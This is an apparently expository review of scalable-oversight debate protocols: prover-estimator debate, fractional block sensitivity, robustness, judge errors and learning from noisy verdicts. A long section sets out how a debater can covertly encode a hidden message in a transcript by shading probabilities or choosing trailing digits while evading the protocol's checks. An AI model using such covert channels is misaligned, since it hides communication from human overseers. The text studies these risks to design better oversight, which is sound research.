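In prover-estimator debate, B no longer has to find the flaw. A, the prover, splits up claims, and B, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. The debate starts with A's answer to the question and B's probability that the right answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

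1. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. A splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. B states a probability for each sub-claim in turn, and a trusted source of randomness draws an outcome with that probability. B may take the earlier outcomes into account.
4. The rule for combining sub-claims turns the outcomes into a verdict on the current claim. A gains if the verdict differs from B's earlier probability in the direction that A named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
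5. A picks one sub-claim, and the next round is about that one.

In the last round, a human judge answers instead. If B has said 0.9 and A has called this too high, A gains 0.9 when the judge says no and loses 0.1 when the judge says yes. A's average payoff is zero if B's probability is right. B's payoff is always the negative of A's.

In an obfuscated argument where one of q sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which, B can say that each sub-claim has a 1/q chance of being false. A then has to bet against one of these probabilities without knowing where the flaw is, so it gains almost nothing.

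An honest A gains if B lies, because B's false probability must eventually conflict with its own later probabilities or with the judge. The stakes rise every round, so one winning bet on such a conflict outweighs all earlier losses. But B might spread its lie over the sub-claims so that no single probability is noticeably wrong. The protocol therefore needs a condition on how A splits a claim.

Let pᵢ be the correct probability for sub-claim i given the earlier outcomes, and qᵢ any other probability that differs from it by less than ε. A split is (ε,ρ)-stable if, for all such qᵢ,

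|P[verdict is yes, using the pᵢ] − P[verdict is yes, using the qᵢ]| < ρε.

This resembles the Lipschitz condition, but ρ must be below 1, and the main theorem sets it to 1/2. Errors in the sub-claims must therefore shrink by at least half as they pass upward, whereas a Lipschitz procedure may multiply them by any K that the designer can tolerate.

For example, take ε = 0.1 and suppose that a claim about caffeine is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If 66 do, lowering each of their probabilities from 1 to 0.9 changes the majority about once in 5,000 draws. This is far below the limit of 0.05, so the split is stable. If only 50 papers support the claim, the same change overturns the majority 99.5% of the time. A claim that requires *all* its sub-claims to be true always fails the condition, because even with a single sub-claim, an error of 0.1 in the sub-claim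 produces an error of 0.1 in the claim.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on questions of length n, an honest A who knows the answers and has a stable argument earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average, whatever B does. They also prove that for every strategy of A, B has a strategy that keeps A's average payoff below about 1/n times the share of questions A answers correctly. If training reaches the equilibrium that the theorem describes, A is right on more than 1 − 4ε of the questions, which is 96% for ε = 0.01.

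Stability matters only for defending true claims. If A offers an unstable argument for a false claim, B can still win. The lack of a stable argument might therefore prevent a system trained this way from establishing some truths, but it does not help the system establish falsehoods.

Unlike the stochastic protocol's guarantee, this one holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so A may be wrong on some of them and go unpunished. B's winning strategy also depends on A's. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In the stochastic protocol, the honest debaters can use the same strategy against every opponent.

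B's strategy may also require a great deal of computation. It has to represent a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers to q sub-claims, and the bound on its size contains a factor of 2^(2q). The proof sets q to a constant times c(8/ε)^c, where n^c is the length of the full argument. With ε = 0.1, c = 2 and the constant set to 1, q is 12,800. The proof shows that a suitable B exists by describing a training process, but nobody could run that process because it needs the correct answers at every step.

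### Does this solve the obfuscation problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other alignment researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it should not much change anybody's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title somewhat misleading.

Irving agreed and said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for obfuscation. He thought most experiments since the original work had been too weak to detect the problem.

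Jacob Pfau, however, asked why the result was not a substantial update. Barnes replied that she had always thought of obfuscation as a problem for honest debaters. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject honest arguments that are long and fragile. Those arguments still fail under the new protocol, and Barnes said it does not solve the examples in the original post. She noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

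The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often a true claim has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their paper does not settle this. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, but she expected some knowledge to have no compact, stable justification. Pfau suggested testing the question on problems such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence in such problems.

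The protocol also assumes that B knows roughly what A knows. When a commenter asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B does not, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones. If A were much stronger, it could make arguments that B could not counter.

### How many sub-claims would have to be false?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to a debate in which B picks the sub-claim, but has B pick at random. A splits the claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If B shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, A loses at once. Otherwise, B draws one sub-claim for the next round. After d rounds, A wins if the judge's answer to the last question matches A's.

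The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. It is also written ρ, but it is never below 1 for a conclusion that can change. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing A's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Now give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program:

ρ = the smallest possible Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

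B uses the weights to choose which sub-claim to check, picking sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If A's conclusion is false, correcting all of A's false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, and B picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ without needing to know which answers are false.

In the example with 99 papers, suppose A says 66 support the claim. The conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of these 66 answers are false, which would leave 49. B therefore gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and ignores the other 33, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

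A second linear program confirms that no other weights do better. It gives a weight w to each sensitive block and maximizes the total weight, provided that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. Spreading the weight evenly over all sets of 17 papers from the 66 also gives a total of 66/17. The two programs always have the same optimal value.

| Papers that A says support the claim | False answers needed to overturn it | ρ | B's chance of picking a false answer |
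|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Li and colleagues round the second row to ρ = 4. In the last row, one false answer is enough, and B's best option is to pick any of the 50 papers. If the rules set a limit of, say, 5, A loses with this argument even if all 50 papers are sound.

B picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so A loses a debate about a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is one in 64. To catch A at least once with probability 1 − δ takes about

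N = ρ^d ln(1/δ)

debates. For δ = 1% that makes 293 debates of three rounds, or 4.8 million of ten rounds. The full argument with 99 sub-claims per split would have about 9 × 10^19 final questions at ten rounds.

This protocol gives a stronger guarantee than the prover-estimator protocol for the same class of problems. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and each debater has an honest strategy that works against any opponent. Applied to the same tree with a deterministic judge, the 2023 protocol needs only one human judgement, but the debaters have to work through all q^d final questions. The new protocol doesn't require them to do that, but it needs a human judgement in every one of the N debates.

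### Could a cleverer protocol do better?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better while the judge remains a black box. Suppose every split in an argument of depth d has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the final questions are different. Then any checker that reaches the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − e needs at least

(1 − 2e)ρ^d

queries to the judge. For ρ = 4, d = 10 and an error of one third, this is about 350,000.

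To see why, suppose the checker asks m final questions. There is always some sensitive block that it asks about with probability at most m/ρ^d. Imagine a second judge who gives the opposite answers on that block and the same answers everywhere else. The correct conclusion is then the opposite, but the checker will usually get the same answers from both judges.

The checker in this theorem is the judge and an honest B together, so the bound also counts the questions B asks its own model of the judge. The bound therefore does not contradict the 2023 protocol, where people answer one question but B has simulated the answers to all the others.

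The bound applies to a particular argument, not only to the worst one of its kind. Li and colleagues suggest going further by relaxing the black-box assumption or by using B's ability to solve the same problems as A, perhaps by letting B exploit the limits on A's computing power. It seems implausible to them that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement, as the proof of IP = PSPACE would require.

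### Can robustness replace the second debater?

The impossibility result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan for a single prover relies on fragile computations, in which any one of the T answers can reverse the output and ρ = T. Chen and colleagues avoid the result by excluding such computations. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers never changes its output. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the computation continues from the changed answers, and the resulting differences in the questions do not count toward ε.

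Suppose M takes a majority vote on 1,001 studies and the judge approves 701 of them. Reversing the verdict takes 201 changed answers, so the vote tolerates errors in 20% of the answers. A prover who wants the wrong verdict has to falsify more than a fifth of them. A verifier that checks 21 answers at random will then find a false one more than 99% of the time, and 21 checks would also be enough for a million studies with the same margin.

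The prover must not be able to alter the list after learning which entries the verifier will check. In the most efficient version, the prover first sends a short fingerprint of the whole list that lets it later reveal single entries but not change them. It then proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that M outputs 1 when run with this list. The verifier asks the judge about a number of random entries proportional to 1/ε. This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

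Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against provers with unlimited power. If M fixes its questions in advance, this version needs on the order of σ/ε judgements to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 2^(−σ). If the questions come in levels, each depending on the answers to the last, the number of judgements also grows with the number of levels. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) likewise avoids the barriers to interactive proofs with an oracle by covering only robust oracle computations.

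An ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. If M asks ℓ questions, every sensitive block contains more than εℓ of them, so a weight of 1/(εℓ) on each question satisfies the linear program, and these weights add up to 1/ε. But a low fractional block sensitivity does not guarantee robustness. Suppose M asks 1,000 questions but its verdict depends on only one. Then ρ is 1, because B can go straight to that question, but changing that one answer, a thousandth of the total, is enough to reverse the verdict.

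The robustness condition is also stricter because it has to hold for every input. A majority vote satisfies it only if no input leads to a close result, whereas fractional block sensitivity depends on the votes in the case at hand.

### What happens when the judge makes a mistake?

Chen and colleagues treat the judge as deterministic, and so do Li and colleagues. The judge then always confirms a correct answer, so an honest A wins the debate with random picks every time. Li and colleagues repeat this debate enough times that they are likely to catch a dishonest A at least once. Read literally, this means A loses overall if it loses a single debate, so one error by the judge is enough to make an honest A lose.

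If the judge errs on each final question independently with probability η, the chance of such a false alarm in N debates is

1 − (1 − η)^N.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, N is 293. A judge who is right 99% of the time would condemn an honest A in about 95% of cases. To keep false alarms below 5% while catching a dishonest A with probability 99%, we need

η ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/N) ≈ 0.011 ρ^(−d).

The required reliability therefore rises exponentially with the depth of the debate. The table's last column assumes that each rater errs independently 10% of the time and that the verifier takes the majority answer.

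| Rounds (ρ = 4) | Debates | Highest error rate per judgement | Raters per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 in 330 | 7 |
| 3 | 293 | 1 in 5,700 | 13 |
| 5 | 4,714 | 1 in 92,000 | 19 |
| 10 | 4.8 million | 1 in 94 million | 31 |

Panels make this practical when most raters agree, because panel size grows only in proportion to the depth. Contested questions need much larger panels. If 55% of raters would give the right answer, a three-round debate needs about 1,300 raters per judgement instead of 13. If opinion is evenly divided, no panel is large enough. The limit on η must also hold for the question that raters find hardest, since a dishonest B can steer every debate towards it. A trusted random draw would prevent this, because the rule for combining sub-claims already determines suitable probabilities for the draw.

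Barnes and Christiano ran into the same difficulty in practice. In their honest arguments, the largest disagreement on a final question was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

The verifier can tolerate more noise by counting A's defeats over many debates. With ρ = 4, three rounds and a judge who errs at most 0.5% of the time, an honest A loses at most 0.5% of debates, while a dishonest A loses at least 1.55%. If the verifier holds 2,000 debates and rejects the claim after 19 or more defeats, the probability of wrongly rejecting it and the probability of wrongly accepting it are both below 1%. This allows an error rate almost thirty times as high as in the table. But η must still be below about ρ^(−d), or an honest A could lose as often as a dishonest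 one.

The single-prover protocol has a milder form of the problem. Its verifier rejects if any check fails, so with 21 checks and a judge who errs 1% of the time, it rejects an honest prover in 19% of cases. Keeping this below 5% requires an error rate of at most one in 410, however long the list is. In the version with random spot checks, the verifier could also count failures. For ε = 0.2 and a judge who errs up to 5% of the time, allowing up to 12 failures in 120 checks keeps both kinds of mistake below 1%.

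Prover-estimator debate does not have this kind of false alarm, because it rewards the debaters in proportion to B's error and never eliminates A for one answer. If 90% of raters would say yes and B states 0.9, the random answers average out. They can still make the reward for honesty hard to detect, because a bet against B's 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.3, while for n = 1,000 an honest A can count on only about 0.001 per debate.

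### Errors that repetition does not remove

Robustness helps more with systematic error than smoothness does, because it depends on how many answers are wrong, not how wrong they are. If M is ε-robust with the ideal judge O*, and the actual raters are wrong on less than a fraction ε of the questions M asks, the verdict is still correct, whether those errors are random, shared by all raters or as harmful as possible.

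However, the prover's lies and the raters' mistakes count toward the same error limit. Suppose M fixes its questions in advance and tolerates errors in 20% of the answers, and the raters are systematically wrong on 15%. The prover then needs to falsify only a little over 5% to reverse the verdict, so the verifier needs 90 checks instead of 21. If the raters are wrong on 20% or more, no number of checks is enough.

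Under fractional block sensitivity, shared errors can make a sound argument inadmissible. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but the raters would wrongly reject 16 of them. The raters' majority is still correct, at 50 to 49. But if A predicts the raters' judgments, it has to state that only those 50 papers support the claim, which gives ρ = 50, and B wins by objecting to the sensitivity. With a limit of 5, A loses this true claim if the raters are wrong about more than four of the 66 papers.

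Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the imperfect judge as a random draw from a collection of judges scattered around O*. They assume that each question has pieces of evidence on which these judges err independently. With enough pieces, a majority vote over them yields a stable argument. The construction follows John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The number of pieces needed per question grows exponentially with the depth of the debate.

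Here stability affects correctness as well as usefulness. If the pieces of evidence share a fault, as the forty studies that used the same exam did, the vote may produce a stable argument for a false conclusion. The protocol does not check that the pieces of evidence are independent, so somebody has to establish this by other means.

None of these conditions covers a bias that affects all human judgement. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving, asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Irving replied that such a bias can make the full computation unsafe even without debate, if people answered every question in it themselves.

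| Condition | Judge error covered | Dependence on length or depth | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Lipschitz | Random variation, and a bias on every question of up to about 0.1/K | Human answers grow with K²; debaters work through all T steps | Every input and any opponent; the honest side wins at least 60% of debates |
| (ε,ρ)-stability | Random variation on average; errors around O* if there is enough independent evidence | Reward for honesty shrinks as 1/n; evidence needed grows exponentially with depth | Average over questions; B's strategy depends on A's |
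| Fractional block sensitivity | None as published; independent errors if panels or counting keep them well below ρ^(−d) | Number of debates grows as ρ^d | Every question and any opponent; close to the best possible with a black-box judge |
| ε-robustness | Any errors, including shared ones, on fewer than a fraction ε of answers, less the prover's own lies; slips during checks if the verifier counts failures | About 1/ε judgements at any length, with a further factor for levels of dependent questions in one version | Every input with a single prover; the cheapest version assumes limited computing power |

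## What can a debater do within the tolerance that noise requires?

The verifier allows A an error of up to 1/(4d) because honest estimates contain sampling error, but a debater could also make small errors on purpose. If 75% of raters would call a study flawed and K = 1, A can state either 75.04% or 74.96%, and B can't expect to win a challenge to either figure.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that A can use this freedom to send a message about something else through the transcript, while defending a true claim and winning about as often as an honest debater would.

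### Two objectives in one debate

Their framework, strategic interactive oversight, treats a debate both as a test of a claim and as a channel of communication. Each debater has a task objective Φ, which is to win, and may have a latent objective Ψ, which is any other effect it wants the debate to have. It tries to maximise

Φ + λΨ,

where λ says how much the latent objective matters to it. Task-admissible latent optimisation means pursuing Ψ while keeping the expected value of Φ above some threshold γ. A doesn't have to bring about a wrong verdict or break a rule of the protocol.

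Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and debater A wins by arguing so. Several sets of true evidence would have won the debate, but A picks the one that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, though nobody had asked about the cause.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar gap in their argument that debate could make an AI research assistant safe to deploy. Debates about a research paper might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, and other methods might be needed to catch errors that are harmful only in combination.

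To measure the effect, Holland and colleagues introduce a hidden variable Q that has nothing to do with the verdict. Hidden-hypothesis disclosure is the mutual information between Q and everything the verifier sees, given the input x:

Ψ = I(Q; verifier's view | X = x).

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. If Q is equally likely to be +1 or −1, disclosure is 0 when the transcript is unrelated to Q and 1 when it determines Q.

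Correct answers can disclose something even without scheming. Suppose a procedure looks for a marked entry in a long list by trying entries at random, and one half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other. The procedure always returns a correct entry, but three times out of four it comes from the half with more marked entries. If Q specifies which half that is, a single correct answer discloses about 0.19 bits.

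*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that in cryptography a proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it discloses nothing extra, if a simulator without the prover's secret could produce transcripts that the verifier cannot tell from real ones. An honest debate comes close to this standard with respect to Q, because its transcript is nearly a random run of M, and anyone who can consult the judge could produce one. The debate protocol does not force a dishonest A to meet the standard.

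### Shading every report

In the strategy that Holland and colleagues analyse, A first estimates each probability honestly and then moves its estimate p̄ by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on Q:

p̂ = p̄ + ΔQ,

cut off at 0 and 1. In the caffeine example, Q might be +1 if coffee companies paid for most of the favourable studies and −1 if they did not. A then overstates every probability slightly in the first case and understates every one in the second.

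An honest B will not object if Δ is below 1/(16d). With high probability, A's estimate is within 1/(16d) of the truth at every step and B's is within 1/(8d). After shading, their figures therefore differ by less than

1/(16d) + 1/(16d) + 1/(8d) = 1/(4d),

and B challenges only at 1/(2d).

Let α be the probability that M outputs 1 with the real judge. Theorem 1 states that, for Δ below 1/(16d),

(α − 1/100) · 299/300 ≤ P[A wins] ≤ α + 1/100 + 1/300.

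If α is 0.7, A wins between 68.8% and 71.3% of debates. Most of that range allows for sampling errors. The shading changes each entry's probability by at most Δ, so by the smoothness condition it changes the verdict's probability by less than KΔ, which is below 1/2400 for any K.

The limit of 1/(16d) is cautious, because by the same addition B stays silent for any Δ up to 5/(16d), or about 0.21 percentage points when K = 1. A is in danger at values of Δ not much larger than this. By Theorem 2, A's chance of winning is at most its chance of getting past B at the first step, plus 1/100. In a debate of 1,000 steps with K = 1 that opens with an evenly split question, this upper bound falls to about one half at Δ = 0.33 percentage points and to 1.2% at 0.36.

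### How the message builds up

When raters are evenly split, an entry is 1 with probability either 0.5 + Δ or 0.5 − Δ, so a single entry reveals almost nothing about Q. But over many such steps, the shift in the expected number of 1s grows faster than the random variation, as in the tied majority vote, and overtakes it when T reaches 1/(4Δ²). Doubling the amount of shading therefore cuts the number of steps needed to a quarter.

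Disclosure follows the same pattern, with each step contributing an amount proportional to Δ². Theorem 3 states that total disclosure is at least of order

h · min{1, Δ²T},

where h is the initial uncertainty about Q in bits. So it grows with the square of the bias and in proportion to the number of rounds, until there is nothing left to disclose. (The paper's discussion section once gives the rate as ΔT, but the theorem and its proof have Δ²T.) The theorem assumes that every probability in the run lies between 0.01 and 0.99, and that Q is uncertain to begin with.

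The appendix gives explicit constants. Let h₂(β) be the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability β. If the initial probability that Q = 1 lies between β and 1 − β, then

Ψ ≥ ½ (h − h₂(β)) · min{1, k Δ²T / (1 − h₂(β))}, with k = 2β(1 − β)/ln 2.

The proof bounds the information in one entry using Pinsker's inequality, which relates that information to the squared difference between the entry's probabilities under the two values of Q. It then adds these bounds over the steps, stopping if B aborts or if an observer would already be fairly sure of Q.

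For example, suppose K = 1, Δ = 0.0004 (0.04 percentage points, just inside the limit), Q is a fair coin flip, and raters are evenly split on every question. Suppose also that the reader of the transcript knows the true probability at every step and guesses Q from whether the transcript contains more 1s than expected.

| Steps | Shift in the expected number of 1s | Random variation (standard deviation) | Reader guesses Q correctly |
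|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 16 | 51% |
| 1 million | 400 | 500 | 79% |
| 4 million | 1,600 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 20 million | 8,000 | 2,236 | 99.98% |

The theorem's lower bound is weak here. With β = 0.11, it guarantees only 0.023 bits after a million steps, while a reader who is right 79% of the time has about a quarter of a bit. But in a debate of ordinary length, this kind of shading reveals almost nothing.

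### Smooth procedures leave the most room

Smoothness limits how much shading can change the verdict, but not what a reader can learn from the rest of the transcript. Even if most of the small shifts in M's entries don't affect its verdict, someone who reads the entries can still count them.

A smaller K even helps A, because it widens the tolerance. Since Δ can be as large as 1/(16d) and d is 150K, disclosure depends on T/K². In an evenly split majority vote, K grows with the square root of T, so A has to shade less as the vote gets longer. The reader in the table would then be right about Q only 50.04% of the time, however long the vote is. If K stays constant, the same reader learns Q with near certainty as T grows.

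This is a problem for debate, because T/K² also determines whether debate saves any human effort. At the break-even length on the published count, where the number of M's questions equals the number of human answers one challenge requires, the reader recovers Q with probability 99.99% if every question is evenly split, whatever K is. On the lower count from Hoeffding's inequality, the probability is still about 94%. Any plan with enough contested questions to make the protocol worthwhile is therefore long enough to convey the message to a reader who can decode it.

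The growth is linear because B and the verifier look at one step at a time. Research on covert communication has studied observers who test the whole exchange. Against such an observer, according to *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024), the longest message a sender can transmit reliably without detection grows only as the square root of the number of channel uses.

### Checking a window of steps

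Holland and colleagues therefore let B make a second kind of challenge, for drift. B may claim that A's reports over the last W steps lean in one direction, even if none of them is far enough off to challenge by itself. The verifier then estimates the true probability at each of the W steps, adds up the signed differences from A's figures, and rules against A if

|Σ (p̂ₛᴼ − p̂ₛ)| ≥ √W/(4d),

where p̂ₛᴼ is the raters' share at step s and p̂ₛ is A's figure. Honest sampling errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √W. Shading that always goes the same way adds up to WΔ.

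By Theorem 4, when A's claim is true, A still wins with probability at least 3/5 if it reports honestly, but with probability at most 1/150 if it shades by 1/(d√W) or more. The debaters take no more samples per step than before, but the verifier has to collect 192d² ln(100W) answers for each of the W steps.

| Window W | Smallest shading certain to be covered (K = 1) | Human answers per drift challenge |
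|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 0.17 points | 510 million |
| 256 steps | 0.042 points | 11 billion |
| 10,000 steps | 0.0067 points | 600 billion |

A window has to cover 256 steps before the guarantee reaches 1/(16d), which Theorem 1 shows is safe for A. Hoeffding's inequality would reduce the number of answers needed at that length to about 850 million, but the number would still grow in proportion to W.

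No fixed window stops disclosure from growing with the length of the debate. If A shades by just under 1/(d√W), then Δ²T is about T/(d²W), so W has to grow in proportion to T to keep Δ²T constant. Holding Δ²T to 1 takes a window of T/d² steps, and even then the reader in the earlier example is right 98% of the time. Auditing that window takes at least 880 human answers for every step of M, far more than running M with real people would take.

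The check also detects only shading in a constant direction. Suppose A moves its reports up at odd steps and down at even steps when Q = +1, and does the reverse when Q = −1. The deliberate deviations cancel over any even number of steps, so B finds no drift. A reader who knows the pattern can still recover Q as easily as before. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, and they say that the check does not make transcripts confidential.

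### Who could read the message?

These results are theorems about a model, and Holland and colleagues report no experiments with AI systems or human judges. Whether the attack matters in practice depends mostly on the reader.

Their model assumes that, if B never aborts, the verifier sees every entry of the transcript, but the verifier in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol needs only the last entry, which smoothness protects. If M outputs 1 in about 70% of runs, that entry discloses less than a millionth of a bit about Q. The message leaks only if someone keeps and reads the full transcript, for example to audit it or to train another model on it. Holland and colleagues suggest restricting access to transcripts or limiting the length of debates, and note that either change could affect how well the debate works.

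The reader must also know what the transcript would have looked like without the shading. In the numerical case, that means knowing the average true probability to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which no human reader could do unaided. Another copy of A might, if its predictions of the raters were that accurate. Mutual information does not account for such limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that depends on what a particular observer can compute, and by such a measure disclosure to a human judge could be close to zero. The formal attack also differs from the bridge example in that it does not involve choosing misleading evidence. Such evidence can influence a judge without any decoding, but the theorems do not measure that influence.

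In another respect, the model may understate the problem. Its verifier sees A's stated probabilities only if B aborts, and a stated probability can carry far more information than a coin toss. The proof relies on this extra information when B does abort. Suppose A takes 100 samples, so that an honest estimate is a whole number of hundredths, such as 0.75. If A adds 0.003 when Q = +1 and subtracts 0.003 when Q = −1, a single report of 0.753 or 0.747 reveals Q.

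A could use the same trick on purpose at every step. If it states probabilities to six decimal places, it can set the last two digits to any number from 00 to 99 while moving its report by at most 0.005 percentage points. A thousand steps would carry a thousand characters of text. The reader would not need to know any true probabilities, and neither kind of challenge would catch it. Making A round its figures would remove most of this capacity for hidden text, and Holland and colleagues list reporting precision among what a designer could change.

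The analysis also assumes that A wants to send the message and that B is honest and does not share that wish. Training that rewards only winning gives A no reason to start shading, but it hardly discourages shading either. At Δ = 1/2400 and K = 1, shading reduces A's wins by less than one in 2,400 debates. Wins and losses are so random here that a developer would have to run more than two million debates with each strategy before a difference of that size equaled even one standard error.

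## Can debaters learn the right answers from a judge who sometimes errs?

The protocols so far assume that the debaters already know how the judge answers, often to within a fraction of a percentage point. A real system has to learn this in training, where it finds out little more than who won each debate. A wrong verdict can therefore make the honest side lose one debate and also give the debaters a false idea of how the judge thinks, which they carry into later debates.

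*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem in online learning, in which a learner makes predictions one at a time and tries to get few of them wrong.

### The learning problem

In their model the judge follows a fixed rule, which takes a question and both sides' arguments and returns yes or no. The debaters do not know the rule, but they know a class of rules that contains it. For example, they might know that a rater distrusts one of ten statistical methods, but not which one. Each training round has four parts:

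1. An adversary picks a question.
2. A predicts the right answer.
3. A and B take turns giving a fixed number of arguments, A for the predicted answer and B against it.
4. The debaters learn the judge's verdict on this exchange.

Nobody tells the debaters the right answer. A round counts as a mistake if A's prediction is wrong, and the aim is to make few mistakes over all of training.

The judge's rule also determines which answer is right. If each side gives one argument, an answer is right when A has an argument for it that wins whatever B replies. The class contains only rules that give each question exactly one right answer. Even when the judge makes no error, the verdict in a particular debate can differ from the right answer, because A may have chosen a weak argument or B may have missed the rebuttal.

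Lechner and colleagues then allow up to k rounds in which the debaters receive a verdict that differs from the rule's. (This k is unrelated to the smoothness constant K.) For most of their results, they assume that A and B cooperate. B still raises objections, but both debaters choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from the judge.

### The debate learning dimension

If every verdict follows the rule, the debate learning dimension, d, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on cooperating debaters who use the best deterministic strategy.

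The formal definition of d uses a tree of all the ways training could go. Each node holds a question and the verdict that came before it, and has one branch for every combination of prediction and arguments the debaters could choose next. The adversary fills in the questions and verdicts, and every path must be consistent with at least one rule in the class. Several rules may still be possible at the end of a path, and the debaters' score is the largest number of mistakes they made under any of them. The debaters choose the path with the lowest score, the adversary chooses the tree that makes this lowest score as high as possible, and d is the resulting score. Lechner and colleagues prove that d is exactly the best mistake bound a deterministic strategy can achieve.

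Ordinary online learning has a similar measure, the Littlestone dimension. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) explains that it equals the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can achieve when it sees the true label after every prediction. Unlike that learner, debaters don't know how many mistakes they have made, so they must keep a separate count of mistakes for every set of right answers that the verdicts have not yet ruled out.

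### An example with two possible answers

Suppose the right answer is the same for every question, either always yes or always no, and the debaters have to find out which. Each side chooses one of two arguments, so there are four possible debates about each question. The judge reaches the right verdict in three of them and the wrong verdict in the fourth. The debaters do not know which debate the judge gets wrong, and it may be a different one for each question.

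If the judge makes no errors, the debaters can choose their arguments at random and predict whatever the majority of earlier verdicts said. Each verdict is right with probability 3/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of s verdicts is wrong with probability at most exp(−2s(3/4 − 1/2)²) = exp(−s/8), so

expected mistakes ≤ 1 + e^(−1/8) + e^(−2/8) + … = 1/(1 − e^(−1/8)) ≈ 8.5.

The debaters therefore make fewer than 9 mistakes on average, however long training lasts. An exact calculation, with ties settled by a coin toss, gives an average of 2.

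The random choice of arguments matters because an adversary that could predict them could make any verdict on a new question look either normal or misleading. Both answers would then remain possible forever, so d is infinite for this class, even though debaters who choose arguments at random learn it quickly.

Now let the adversary corrupt each of the first 3k rounds with probability 1/3, which makes k corrupted rounds on average. In a corrupted round the verdict is wrong whatever the debaters argue. Every round has a new question, and the misleading debate is equally likely to be any of the four. The probability of a right verdict is then

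2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2.

The verdicts are now fair coin tosses and contain no information about the right answer, so every strategy is wrong half the time and makes at least 3k/2 mistakes on average.

If the debaters saw labels instead of verdicts, the adversary would have to corrupt half of the labels to hide the answer, so k corrupted labels would cause only k mistakes. With verdicts, corrupting a third is enough because a quarter of the correctly judged debates already mislead the debaters.

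The damage also depends on the direction of the errors. If each verdict is independently right with probability q above one half, the majority strategy makes 1/(2(2q − 1)²) mistakes on average over unlimited training. The table compares a judge whose verdicts are sometimes reversed at random, whether right or wrong, with one whose affected verdicts are always wrong.

| Share of rounds affected | Verdict reversed at random | Verdict always wrong |
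|---|---|---|
| None | 2 mistakes | 2 mistakes |
| 10% | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 25% | 8 | 32 |
| One third | 18 | Half of all predictions |

Independent random reversals slow learning but do not prevent it unless they affect half the rounds. Errors that always point away from the truth can prevent it at a lower rate. There is some evidence that AI judges' errors tend in one direction. In 14 of 20 sets of results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of a wrong answer. A weaker pair of models split its errors more evenly between endorsing wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

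### How much each wrong verdict can cost

For other classes of rules, a single wrong verdict can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose the debaters repeatedly face one question, such as whether caffeine improves learning, and have 4d possible arguments. At most one of these arguments ever persuades the judge, and it works whichever debater makes it. The right answer is yes if there is such an argument and no otherwise.

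The debaters try two arguments in each debate, so they need 2d debates to try them all. Until they find the persuasive one, both answers remain possible. The best they can do is predict yes half the time and no half the time, which results in d mistakes.

An adversary who can make the judge err k times can hide the persuasive argument the first k times it comes up. The debaters must then try each argument k + 1 times to rule it out. That takes 2d(k + 1) debates, and a deterministic strategy can be wrong in half of them, or d(k + 1). With 40 arguments, d is 10, and five wrong verdicts raise the possible mistakes from 10 to 60. Lechner and colleagues prove that even randomised strategies make on the order of kd mistakes in this example.

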